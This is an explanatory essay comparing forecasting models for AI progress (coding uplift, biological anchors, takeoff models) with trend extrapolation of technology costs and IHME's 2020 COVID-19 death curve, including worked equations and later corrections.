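The AI Futures Project had wanted to forecast from this kind of data since 2025. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, proposed what they considered the best simple model for predicting an automated coder. It uses coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it. An AI that doesn't help has an uplift of 1, so the model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

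wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 now, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Going from 1 to 19 takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. These are the waits, in months, for other starting points and doubling times:

| Uplift now | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 8 months |
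|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 31 | 44 | 71 |
| 1.2 | 23 | 33 | 53 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 | 34 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 21 |

Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as something like a lower bound. It comes from a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this estimate was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The high value, 4, is the geometric mean from an internal Anthropic survey in April 2026. With a five-month doubling time, the automated coder arrives between September 2027 and spring 2030, depending on the uplift within this range.

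Subtracting the one makes the forecast sensitive to measurement errors when uplift is small. An uplift of 1.2 is only 15% higher than an uplift of 1.04, but uplift minus one is five times as large, which shifts the forecast by a year. This sensitivity should fade as uplift grows. If engineers work twice as fast with AI, an error of 0.1 in measured uplift moves the date by less than a month.

The doubling time also relies heavily on Anthropic's surveys of its staff, in which coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore doubled about every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the later figure, was ahead of the company's long-run trend. Kokotajlo lengthened it further, to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who sensed that growth was slower.

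People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. If the employees always overstated the gain from AI (uplift minus one) by the same factor, the doubling time would still be right, but excitement about a new model could easily increase the exaggeration. The employees may also be confused about what they are estimating. For example, in the 33-parameter model, AI that is equivalent to having four times as many engineers makes coding only twice as fast.

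The three-parameter model looks quite different from Kwa's, but his model contains it. In his equations uplift is 1 ÷ (1 − f), and a little algebra gives:

uplift − 1 = f ÷ (1 − f) = (C × S ÷ E₅₀)^v

So if effective compute grows at a steady rate, uplift minus one has a constant doubling time, as the smaller model assumes. With 13-fold growth a year, Kwa's range for 1/v corresponds to doubling times of about five to 14 months. Kokotajlo's five months is at the fast end of that range. His threshold, an uplift of 20, is also lower. It corresponds to 95% automation in Kwa's model, where 99% automation corresponds to an uplift of 100. Kwa's model covers all AI research and not just coding, so the comparison isn't exact, but the doubling time and the threshold account for most of the gap between 2028 and 2032.

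The 33-parameter model contains much the same curve, except that the automated share of coding heads towards 105% instead of 100%. The higher limit is meant to let AI eventually do every coding task, which Kwa's own model rules out. AI reaches full automation at about the point where Kwa's curve, with the same slope and midpoint, would be at 95%. Kwa calls the 105% "somewhat arbitrary". Far from full automation, uplift minus one grows almost exponentially in all three models.

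### When the models agree

Kwa's forecast was similar to that of the larger AI Futures Model, which he took as a sign that the larger model's conclusions are "fairly robust to simplifications". That fairly describes his test, since he removed parts of the model and still got a similar forecast, so those parts probably weren't responsible for it. But both models use the same automation curve and equation for algorithmic progress, and he took his parameter ranges from "other AI timelines models and asking around". If either shared equation is wrong, both forecasts will be wrong.

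The August update made a stronger claim about agreement. The project now had three ways to estimate the effective compute an automated coder needs: the old extrapolation of time horizons, a method based on coding uplift, and one based on the leading AI company's revenue. That revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The forecasters extended that relationship to the revenue they expected the company to have when it first built an automated coder.

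The forecasters gave uplift the most weight because it is easier to say how much uplift an automated coder would provide than what its time horizon or its maker's revenue would be. Revenue also depends on things besides capability, such as profit margins and how much computing power the company devotes to customers. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected growth to slow and used a rate of five to seven times a year.

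The dates were close together. Lifland and colleagues called this "a somewhat encouraging sign", and Kokotajlo, whose three results were almost the same, became slightly more confident. He pointed out that he had guessed the parameters without working out what dates they implied.

Agreement between forecasts is informative only to the extent that their methods could have disagreed. Suppose three forecasts each have a typical error of 24 months. Averaging them reduces the typical error to about 14 months if their errors are unrelated, but only to about 22 months if the errors have a correlation of 0.8.

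The errors of these three methods are probably closely related, because all three use the same projections of computing power and staff and the same equations for how AI speeds up research. They differ only in how they estimate the effective compute needed for an automated coder. Much of their data also comes from the same few companies during the same boom, so a better coding model would raise time horizons, survey answers and revenue at once.

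The same forecasters also chose the parameters for all three models. They acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased towards confirming what they already believed. As a precaution, they tried not to look at the results while choosing values, although Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters. This stops a forecaster from adjusting a number until the date looks right, but it can't do much about one who already expects automated coders soon and so finds a low threshold plausible in all three models.

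The forecasters' dates differed far more than the dates from Kokotajlo's different methods. After each forecaster had adjusted the model's output by judgement, the median dates for an automated coder were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. They gave a 90% probability that it would arrive by April 2030, January 2050 and October 2070 respectively. They used the same model and had read the same evidence, so the forecast seems to depend more on who chooses the parameters than on which trend they extend.

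New evidence soon tested part of the shared machinery. In November 2026 METR published its assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. METR's main estimate, as summarised in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model.

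The agreement in August did not reveal this problem, because all three methods used the same equations for the speed-up. A factor of 1.7 by October would have been hard to reach in Kwa's model too. In his equations, AI multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by (1 ÷ (1 − f))^α, where f is the share of research tasks that AI does. A factor of 1.7 requires f to be 78% with α at the top of his range, and 92% with α in the middle. Since f is at most 50% in January 2026, it reaches 78% by October only if the parameters are all near the most favourable ends of his ranges.

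How badly the models did depends on METR's uncertain estimate of the acceleration, which ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across its analyses of the benchmarks. Lorica notes that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, it would have contributed a factor of about 1.3, which Kwa's model can produce with AI doing just over half of research tasks. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Still, if the models were wrong, they underestimated how much AI would help research before it could automate coding. The largest of the changes that delayed the 2025 forecast had reduced its estimate of this effect.

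### Overfitting and missing factors

Kwa argues that complex models are prone to overfitting, meaning they match accidents in past data and then predict badly. This is a standard reason to prefer simple models, but it doesn't quite apply to the AI Futures Model. Overfitting comes from estimating too many parameters from too little data, and the forecasters chose most of the model's 33 parameters by judgement. The more serious problem is that many different parameter settings match the limited historical data but give very different dates.

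Mistakes are also harder to spot in a large model than in the three-parameter one, which anyone can check in a minute. In August the project corrected an approximation in its model, which had treated the current pace of progress as if AI contributed nothing to it. This did little harm while AI hardly helped with research, but as AI became more useful, the approximation would have made the model predict the automated coder too early. The model had also let companies benefit from new algorithms without first spending time training an AI that used them, which made very fast progress after the automated coder look more likely than it should have. The team took months to notice either problem.

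But the small models are clear partly because they leave out things that might matter. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) argues that the growth of time horizons probably depended on exponential growth in computing power. It projects that if that growth slowed, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend line implies. The projection assumes that AI doesn't begin to improve its own software rapidly without extra computing power, a possibility the AI Futures Model tries to forecast. Even so, the seven-year delay is longer than the gap between Kwa's forecast and the three-parameter one.

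Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model both include a slowdown in the growth of computing power. The three-parameter model leaves out computing power, so it can only be right while the conditions behind the current doubling time last. Assuming that they will last is tolerable over 21 months but much less safe over 44 months or more, because the forecast then runs into 2030, when Kwa expects computing power to be growing more slowly. The simple model is therefore least reliable when it gives a late date.

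None of the three models represents training data separately, and the largest simply assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms.

Readers of Kwa's note disagreed about whether he had removed uncertainty or only hidden it. One objected that a good model of an uncertain subject should give uncertain answers, and that Kwa seemed to count the range from 2028 to 2049 as a fault in itself. Kwa replied that forecasters use time horizon to predict how much AI will automate, but don't understand the link well and could measure uplift directly instead. He admitted that his own estimate of uplift was an educated guess, but said the project's estimates about time horizons were educated guesses too.

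Kwa is right about what to measure, but the objection still holds for his forecast. The uplift data didn't exist when he wrote it, and replacing one guess with another that has a narrower range makes the forecast look more certain without adding any knowledge. A member of the AI Futures Project doubted that uplift gave tighter estimates yet, but thought it might by the end of 2026.

One way to test whether a missing factor matters is to add it to the model. One reader extended Kwa's model to include more general bottlenecks between tasks, which economists tend to regard as crucial, and found that these bottlenecks delayed automation by perhaps two years. The shape of the automation curve and the growth of computing power seemed to matter much more.

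The shape of that curve is hard to check. In the middle of Kwa's range, once AI does most research tasks, each tenfold increase in effective compute cuts the share left for people by slightly more than half. This is a natural assumption, but the last few per cent of tasks could be much harder than the rest, or AI could master them all at about the same time. The eight-parameter and 33-parameter models both assume a logistic curve, so choosing one over the other doesn't settle this.

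A detailed model can also be useful because it makes claims about the present that people can check. After METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project tried several simple extrapolations, which put the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. It also kept only the full model's runs in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. The median of those runs was February 2027. That median is weak evidence for a date, because even with Kokotajlo's parameters it relies on fewer than one run in 25, and guesses about extreme parameter values determine how those runs turn out. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later.

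In the typical surviving run, however, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. The simple extrapolation of research taste gave a later date partly because it usually started from a lower level. The evidence about AI's actual level is mixed. Claude Mythos 5 made poor choices when METR gave it an open-ended research task, but in preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks whose answers a program can check.

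## Biological anchors: a compute-based forecast from 2020 and what became of it

The AI Futures Model and Kwa's model both track progress in effective compute, as Ajeya Cotra's report on biological anchors did in 2020. Cotra used the human brain to estimate how much computation transformative AI would need. She wrote the report at Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, and posted it that September as *Draft report on AI timelines*. She described the numbers as "very much in flux" and asked people not to share the main graphs widely without the context.

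She asked when an AI project could afford to train a single model that would be transformative once many copies were running. She split this question into how many arithmetic operations the training would take with 2020 methods and when somebody could pay for them.

### Six anchors

Nobody had trained such a model, so Cotra treated the brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough. It isn't obvious what counts as the brain's training, though, and she used six different answers. These are the central estimates and weights in Epoch AI's summary:

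| Anchor | What it counts | Operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A human brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Training a brain-sized neural network, with feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Training a model with a brain's processing power but only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
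| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | All the computation animals have done since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low.

For the evolution anchor, she assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors were alive at any time and that the average one computed as much as a nematode worm. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The lifetime anchor also implied a substantial chance that a model trained with about as much computation as AlphaStar, an AI that plays the video game StarCraft, would already be transformative.

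The horizon anchors have 65% of the weight between them. For these, Cotra assumed that a transformative model would do about as many operations per subjective second as a brain, where a subjective second is the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. She gave it the number of parameters (adjustable values) that is typical for a neural network of that size. Scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's size and the data it needs, then gave the number of data points:

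training computation = operations per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

The middle term is the effective horizon length, which is roughly how much data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. It is about a second's worth of data for a language model predicting the next word, but might be months' worth for a model learning to run a long research project. Cotra considered the horizon length the largest uncertainty in the report.

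### From operations to a year

Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020 and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest country's GDP.

The calculation for the medium-horizon anchor goes roughly like this, if the largest training run of 2025 costs $1 billion and algorithms double in efficiency every two and a half years:

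| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Operations per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Operations for $1 billion | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| The same, counting better algorithms since 2020 | 1.6 × 10²⁷ |
| Operations needed | 3 × 10³⁴ |
| Shortfall | about 19 million-fold, or 24 doublings |
| Doubling time with all three trends combined | 9 months |
| Wait | about 18.6 years, to 2043 |

By then the training run would cost over $600 billion. That is more than 1% of US GDP, so the spending limit would delay the date by about a year.

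A tenfold error is 3.3 doublings, so it moves the date by 2.6 years while all three trends continue and by about four years once spending reaches its limit. The lifetime and evolution anchors are 13 orders of magnitude apart, so choosing between them moves the date by more than 30 years.

The full model's median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. The model gave a probability of about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Strictly, these are probabilities that somebody could afford the computation. Cotra thought they were too high for the following few years, when other obstacles might delay transformative AI, and too low for the distant future, when researchers would probably have found another way to build it.

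### The objection that biology tells us nothing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, attacked the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imagined dialogue with several generations of forecasters. One is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain does 10¹³ operations a second. He forecast that supercomputers would match it by about 2010 and concluded that human-level AI would arrive around then. Supercomputers reached that speed two years earlier than he forecast, but human-level AI did not arrive when he expected.

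Yudkowsky argues that the date depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind takes at each level of knowledge. Moravec could plot only the first, and not knowing either of the other two was enough to ruin the forecast.

Yudkowsky also compares computation with energy use. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because computers and brains use energy differently. They also use computation differently, so he thinks the brain's operation count is equally uninformative. In his view, a forecast that adds the computation needed for training, or for evolution, makes the same mistake as Moravec's but with a larger number.

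The comparison is a persuasive objection to treating the brain's compute as the amount AI requires, but a weaker one to a forecast that spreads its weight over 13 orders of magnitude and includes a trend for better algorithms. That trend, however, was a very rough proxy for Yudkowsky's second factor, and it turned out to be the worst estimate in the 2020 report.

Yudkowsky was less accurate about where progress would come from. He suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up to Cotra's estimate of brain size, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. Later models added other training methods, so they aren't a clean test of this, but they are still large neural networks. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective of February 2026 finds that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky seemed to expect had happened, and that "effective FLOPs" (effective compute) had remained a good measure of progress. It gives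 him credit for his broader argument that AI would arrive before 2050, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because people would find something better.

### A bound in theory, a median in practice

Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, replied to Yudkowsky in December 2021 by repeating his earlier argument that the report bounds how late transformative AI is likely to arrive. Cotra had estimated the cost of one brute-force route to it. Karnofsky argued that by the time anyone can afford that route, somebody will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one. If AI is developed in a completely different way, as Yudkowsky expected, it will probably arrive sooner, and the bound will still hold.

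Yudkowsky had anticipated this. A route gives an upper bound only if it would eventually work, and he thought Cotra's probably wouldn't, while Karnofsky thought a slightly modified version probably would. Their main disagreement was about whether the route would work, which could not be resolved by estimating the brain's computation.

Even if Karnofsky was right, the argument limits only how late transformative AI is likely to be, and he set limits in both directions. He could sympathise with anyone who put the chance by 2060 between 25% and 75%, and for 2036 his range was 10% to 50%. The compute needed for a brute-force route can't justify the 50% ceiling, because another route might need less. His other reasons for the ceiling were that 15 years might be too short to assemble the right training data, and that he saw no particular reason to expect a new paradigm so soon. In his answer to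 Yudkowsky, he accepted that people with independent reasons for expecting AI soon would find no positive argument in the report for changing their minds.

Most of the evidence suggests that people used the report as a central estimate. Cotra recommended this in the report, after weighing reasons her numbers might be too cautious against reasons they might be too bold. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she recalled that the model's results were close to her overall view at the time, which was about a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky introduced a set of reports that included hers as almost entirely about "one number: the year by which transformative AI will be developed".

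In a comment on Cotra's announcement, one early reader argued that everybody's forecast should be a variation on her model, and then disagreed with her about the computation required. This is a sensible way to use a model with such a clear structure, but it doesn't use the model as a bound either.

How the report was used mattered because Open Philanthropy, which had commissioned it, had most of the money in AI safety, according to an estimate in Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022). In December 2025 Yudkowsky wrote in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that the funder's position had seemed to centre on Cotra's 30-year median and that such beliefs were "in control of funding". He asked people to check this belief, and there is some evidence against the part about funding. Karnofsky's own median was ten years later than Cotra's. When Cotra shortened her forecast in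 2022, she wrote that this should in theory move money towards AI risk but in practice wouldn't, because the funder already wanted to spend more than it could find good grants for.

### What happened to the inputs

In that 2022 update, Cotra moved her median from 2050 to 2040 and raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her main reason was that she now thought a model that could automate most of AI research would be enough, since the resulting AIs could soon do the rest. She had previously imagined a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can. The change also made short-horizon training look more promising, because code gives quick feedback. She had also underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten. By the arithmetic above, correcting that error brings the forecast forward by about two and a half years.

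The larger error was in algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective relies on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who compared the forecast's inputs with Epoch AI's measurements. The forecasts of spending and hardware prices held up well, even though they largely implied the data-centre boom. But algorithms became about three times as efficient each year, while Cotra had expected about 1.3 times. Effective compute therefore grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. For the years after 2025, Cotra's trends imply growth of only about 2.5-fold a year, because she expected spending to be rising more slowly by then.

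Here is the medium-horizon calculation again, from the same starting point in 2025 but with faster growth:

| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years per order of magnitude | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (Cotra's later trends) | 2.6 | 2043 |
| 5.6-fold (algorithms improving threefold) | 1.3 | 2034 |
| 10.7-fold (all of Epoch AI's figures) | 1.0 | 2032 |

Changing the algorithmic trend alone brings the date forward by about nine years, without any change to the anchor.

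Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a study of six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 model had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years because researchers can directly optimise for a narrow benchmark but not for transformative AI. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to discover. Even the 16-month rate would have given only 1.7-fold growth a year, far below threefold, so her choice of evidence contributed more to the error than her adjustment did.

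Some critics had noticed this weakness. The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the elaborate model mostly restated an assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper, and that the algorithmic forecast deserved even less trust. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that Cotra had used single values for the trends instead of distributions. As a result, the model included a great deal of uncertainty about the threshold but almost none about the growth rate.

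Even the corrected inputs are uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates algorithmic gains at about sixfold a year, twice the figure Crox used. Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) states that public estimates of the company's training computation had typically been too high. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. In the worked example above, a billion-dollar run in 2025 could use 4 × 10²⁶.

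The two kinds of error are connected because outsiders estimate algorithmic progress by comparing models' abilities to the computation used to train them. If they overestimate the computation a model used, they underestimate how good its algorithms are. Their estimate of total progress can therefore be roughly right even when they misjudge how much came from hardware and how much from algorithms.

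The split still matters when placing today's models on Cotra's scale. A run of 10²⁶ operations in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁸ operations with 2020 methods if algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, and about 5 × 10³⁰ if they have improved sixfold a year. Both figures are well above the worked example's prediction of 4 × 10²⁷ for 2026, and both lie between the lifetime anchor and the short-horizon one. They differ by a factor of 64, or nearly five years of progress at the rate Cotra expected.

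The anchors themselves are harder to assess. Models seem to have passed the lifetime anchor without transforming the economy, which fits the low weight Cotra gave it. METR's finding that AIs can do tasks far longer than a few seconds doesn't rule out the short-horizon anchor, although the retrospective concludes that it does. METR measures how long a task takes a person, while Cotra's horizon is how much data it takes to judge a change during training, so a model that learned mostly from quick feedback might still manage long tasks.

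### Davidson's model and its correction

Cotra's trends did not account for the possibility that AI would help with AI research. In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), added this in a model of takeoff speeds. He defined takeoff as the time between an AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and one that could automate all of them. According to Coefficient Giving, his best guess was that the second AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first, and his model's median takeoff time was only three years.

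At 2.5-fold growth a year, a 10,000-fold increase would take ten years. In Davidson's model it takes three, which requires growth to average more than 20-fold a year. Growth is this fast because each newly automated task speeds up research on chips and algorithms, so the next task is automated sooner. Davidson took the requirement for full automation mostly from Cotra's anchors, and adding this feedback brought the median forward by about ten years, from 2053 to 2043 according to Astral Codex Ten.

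The AI Futures Project says that correcting the key parameters moves the median of Davidson's model from about 2040 to about 2030. Crox also arrived at 2030. The retrospective attributes his result to putting Epoch AI's numbers into the model, but the faster growth in computation and algorithms moved full automation only from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from his assumption that the AIs of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, a percentage he admitted was hard to support with data. He used it to work out how much more effective compute full automation would take, which cut the requirement from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³².

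So about half of the correction comes from measurement and half from a new guess. The correction also involves some hindsight. Alexander remarks that 2030 "matches the current vibes", but many combinations of changes would give the same date. In 2022, Cotra had already moved her median ten years earlier, mostly for reasons other than the algorithmic trend. Nobody can check the 2050 median until transformative AI arrives, but Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was too low by every later measurement.

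Crox's second change also removed the biology, because his requirement starts from what existing AI can do instead of from the brain. The AI Futures Model and Kwa's model do much the same with time horizons and the share of research tasks that AI can handle. They still multiply hardware by algorithms and project when the total will cross a threshold, as Cotra did. In 2020 AI could do so little useful research that she had no such starting point, and the brain was a reasonable substitute. Forecasters now have better evidence about the threshold, though much of it is still guesswork.

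## Simple extrapolation outside AI: technology costs and COVID-19 deaths

People have been extending trends in other fields for decades, and we can now check many of their forecasts against what happened, which we can't yet do for transformative AI. Simple extrapolation has predicted technology costs quite well, and researchers have measured how large its errors tend to be. It went badly wrong in spring 2020, when an American institute fitted a curve to COVID-19 deaths and the White House relied on the resulting forecast.

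### Fifty-three falling costs

Gordon Moore of Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Many other technologies follow a similar but slower pattern, with their costs falling by a roughly steady percentage each year. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) tested how far a forecaster could have relied on this pattern.

They gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies, including transistors, DNA sequencing, polystyrene, Japanese beer and American milk, and kept the 53 that had clearly become cheaper. For every possible starting year in the data, they calculated a technology's average yearly change in cost over the previous five years and assumed that it would continue for up to 20 more. This procedure, known as hindcasting, gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

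Their model is a random walk with drift:

log(cost next year) = log(cost this year) + average yearly change + random shock

The drift in a random walk is the average yearly change. METR instead draws a straight line through its time horizons, which are the nearest AI equivalent to these cost records. After an unusually good year, a forecaster using a trend line expects the cost to return to the line, while one using a random walk treats the gain as permanent and starts the next forecast from the new cost. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially for short-range forecasts.

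Forecasts from a random walk go wrong because future shocks accumulate and because the forecaster has the drift slightly wrong. Suppose the yearly shocks are independent and each has a variance of K². Over t years their variances add up to K²t. The forecaster estimates the drift by averaging m past changes, each of which contains a shock, so the estimate has a variance of K²/m. Extending the drift for t years multiplies its error by t and the variance by t², which gives K²t²/m. The total is:

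expected squared error = K² × (t + t²/m)

Here is what that means for a technology with K = 0.15, which is the value Farmer and Lafond estimated for solar panels. The typical error is one standard deviation, written as the factor by which the real cost would be above or below the forecast:

| Years ahead (t) | t + t²/m with m = 10 | Typical error | t + t²/m with m = 40 | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
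| 1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 1.5 | 5.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 20 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 60 | 3.2 | 30 | 2.3 |

Having 40 years of data instead of ten makes almost no difference to next year's forecast, but it halves the expected squared error 20 years ahead. Future shocks and error in the estimated drift contribute equally when the forecast horizon, t, equals the length of the record, m. At longer horizons, error in the drift contributes more.

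With real costs, the errors grew the further ahead the forecast was, much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The shocks aren't independent, because good or bad years tend to follow years of the same kind. Farmer and Lafond corrected for this with one extra parameter, which they chose to match the errors and applied to every technology. They therefore partly fitted the size of the errors after the fact, but how the errors grew over 20 years was a real test of the formula.

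The errors also shrank as Farmer and Lafond used more history, raising m from 4 to 16, which suggests that most of the technologies kept improving at much the same rate. Some trends changed, but not often or sharply enough to ruin the forecasts.

The test somewhat favored extrapolation, though, because Farmer and Lafond chose the 53 technologies from their complete records and already knew which ones had improved. Nuclear power's costs rose, but a forecaster in its early days would not have known to leave it out. Progress also tended to be a little slower than forecast when the forecasts looked more than about 11 years ahead.

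Technologies that improved faster were also less predictable. The cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest of the 53 to improve, halved about every ten months on average, but its yearly improvement typically differed from the average by as much as the average itself. AI time horizons have grown faster than that, even on METR's estimate that they double every seven months, so these cost records can't show how large forecast errors should be for AI.

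### Solar power

The price of solar panels fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to 82 cents in 2013, in 2013 dollars. Farmer and Lafond used 33 years of price changes, which averaged a fall of about 10% a year, to forecast prices up to 2030. Their formula gives a central forecast of about 15 cents for 2030, with a 95% interval from 2 cents to just over a dollar, a more than fiftyfold range. They put the chance that panels would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%.

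Simple trends in solar costs did better than many detailed energy models, which repeatedly underestimated how fast prices would fall. Extending the trend in solar output worked much less well. Farmer and Lafond briefly extrapolated it and found that solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027, while a high-renewables scenario from the International Energy Agency had it supplying only 16% of electricity by 2050. With 2027 only weeks away, solar is nowhere near 20% of the world's energy. Farmer and Lafond had warned that production was more likely than cost to depart from exponential growth, and they gave no error range for this extrapolation. A good record for one trend doesn't necessarily carry over to another, even within the same technology.

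Adding an obvious cause to the model doesn't necessarily improve its forecasts. If costs fall because manufacturers learn from experience, cumulative production should predict them better than time does. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that their errors were usually in the same direction and of similar size. Production of many technologies grows roughly exponentially, so the two methods give much the same forecast.

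### A bell curve for an epidemic

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, published its first forecast of American COVID-19 deaths on 26 March 2020. IHME fitted a curve to the deaths so far and extended it, mainly to estimate when hospitals would be busiest. Most epidemic models instead simulate how people infect each other.

The institute's technical description, *Appendix B* (2020), gives the equation for cumulative deaths per head by day t:

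D(t) = (p ÷ 2) × (1 + erf(α(t − β)))

Here erf is the error function, another S-shaped curve. The final death rate is p, the day on which deaths peak is β, and α controls how fast the epidemic rises and falls. The slope of this curve gives the daily deaths:

D′(t) = (pα ÷ √π) × e^(−α²(t − β)²)

This is a bell curve, so it is symmetric around its peak. If daily deaths rose 20-fold in the three weeks before the peak, they have to fall 20-fold in the three weeks after it. Deaths then fall by a larger percentage each day, reaching 1/160,000 of their highest level six weeks after the peak. An outbreak that peaked at 2,000 deaths a day would by then be down to one death every 80 days. The national forecast fell more gently because it added up states with different peaks, but it still had deaths dropping below ten a day by about the start of June. The equation cannot produce a long plateau or a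 second wave.

IHME chose a rigid curve because it makes forecasts from noisy data more stable. That was a reasonable concern in March, when a more flexible curve could have produced almost any forecast. But deaths were still rising in most American states, so their own data contained hardly any information about the decline. The forecast of the decline came from the equation and from places where deaths had already peaked. Estimating the ceiling of an S-curve before growth slows has the same problem.

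IHME let the peak depend on when a place had introduced social distancing, using Wuhan as the reference. In *Caution Warranted*, published that April, Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell (2020) objected that this assumed distancing worked equally well everywhere. They pointed out that Hubei, the province that includes Wuhan, had the most complete death curve, and that China had imposed stricter measures than other countries after only 17 deaths. They also noted that curves which fit the early part of an epidemic equally well can imply very different durations and death tolls. They thought the model might be reliable only for short-term projections.

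### What happened to the forecast

IHME's central forecast for total American deaths by early August changed like this:

| Date of forecast | Deaths |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2020 | 81,000 |
| Just before 5 April | 93,531 |
| 5 April | 81,766 |
| 8 April | 60,415 |
| 4 May | 134,475 |
| 20 May | 143,357 |

The early April figures come from National Review, and the others from IHME. Deaths passed 60,000 around the beginning of May, about three weeks after IHME forecast roughly that many in total by August. By the end of May they had reached 107,000, which was still within the first forecast's range of 38,000 to 162,000. The original interval therefore did better than the famous revised central estimate.

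The institute changed the model several times. By late April the model added together 13 bell curves with peaks two days apart, which could produce a flatter or lopsided peak. But each curve still fell as quickly as it rose, so the change could postpone the decline by only a couple of weeks. On 4 May the institute combined the fitted curve with a model of how the disease spreads, which could show deaths rising again if people had more contact. Its forecast for August was then more than double the one it made in early April.

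In IHME's *Why our COVID-19 total death projections for the United States* (2020), Emmanuela Gakidou, one of the lead modellers, said the main reason was that states had not kept strict distancing in place until the end of May, as the original model assumed. She added that peaks in several countries were turning out flatter and longer than expected. This second reason is an error in the shape of the curve, and it would have mattered even if every state had kept distancing in place. The Cato Institute called the easing of restrictions "a convenient excuse" for a forecast that was obviously wrong.

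### The White House and the 60,000 figure

Deborah Birx, the White House's COVID-19 response coordinator, presented the model at a press briefing on 31 March. She said that it gave the most detail about the likely course of the epidemic, but that it "assumes full mitigation" (White House, 2020). She also showed other research groups' estimates of 1.5 to 2.2 million deaths without mitigation and 100,000 to 200,000 with it. The administration used the model and these estimates to explain why it was extending its distancing guidelines to 30 April.

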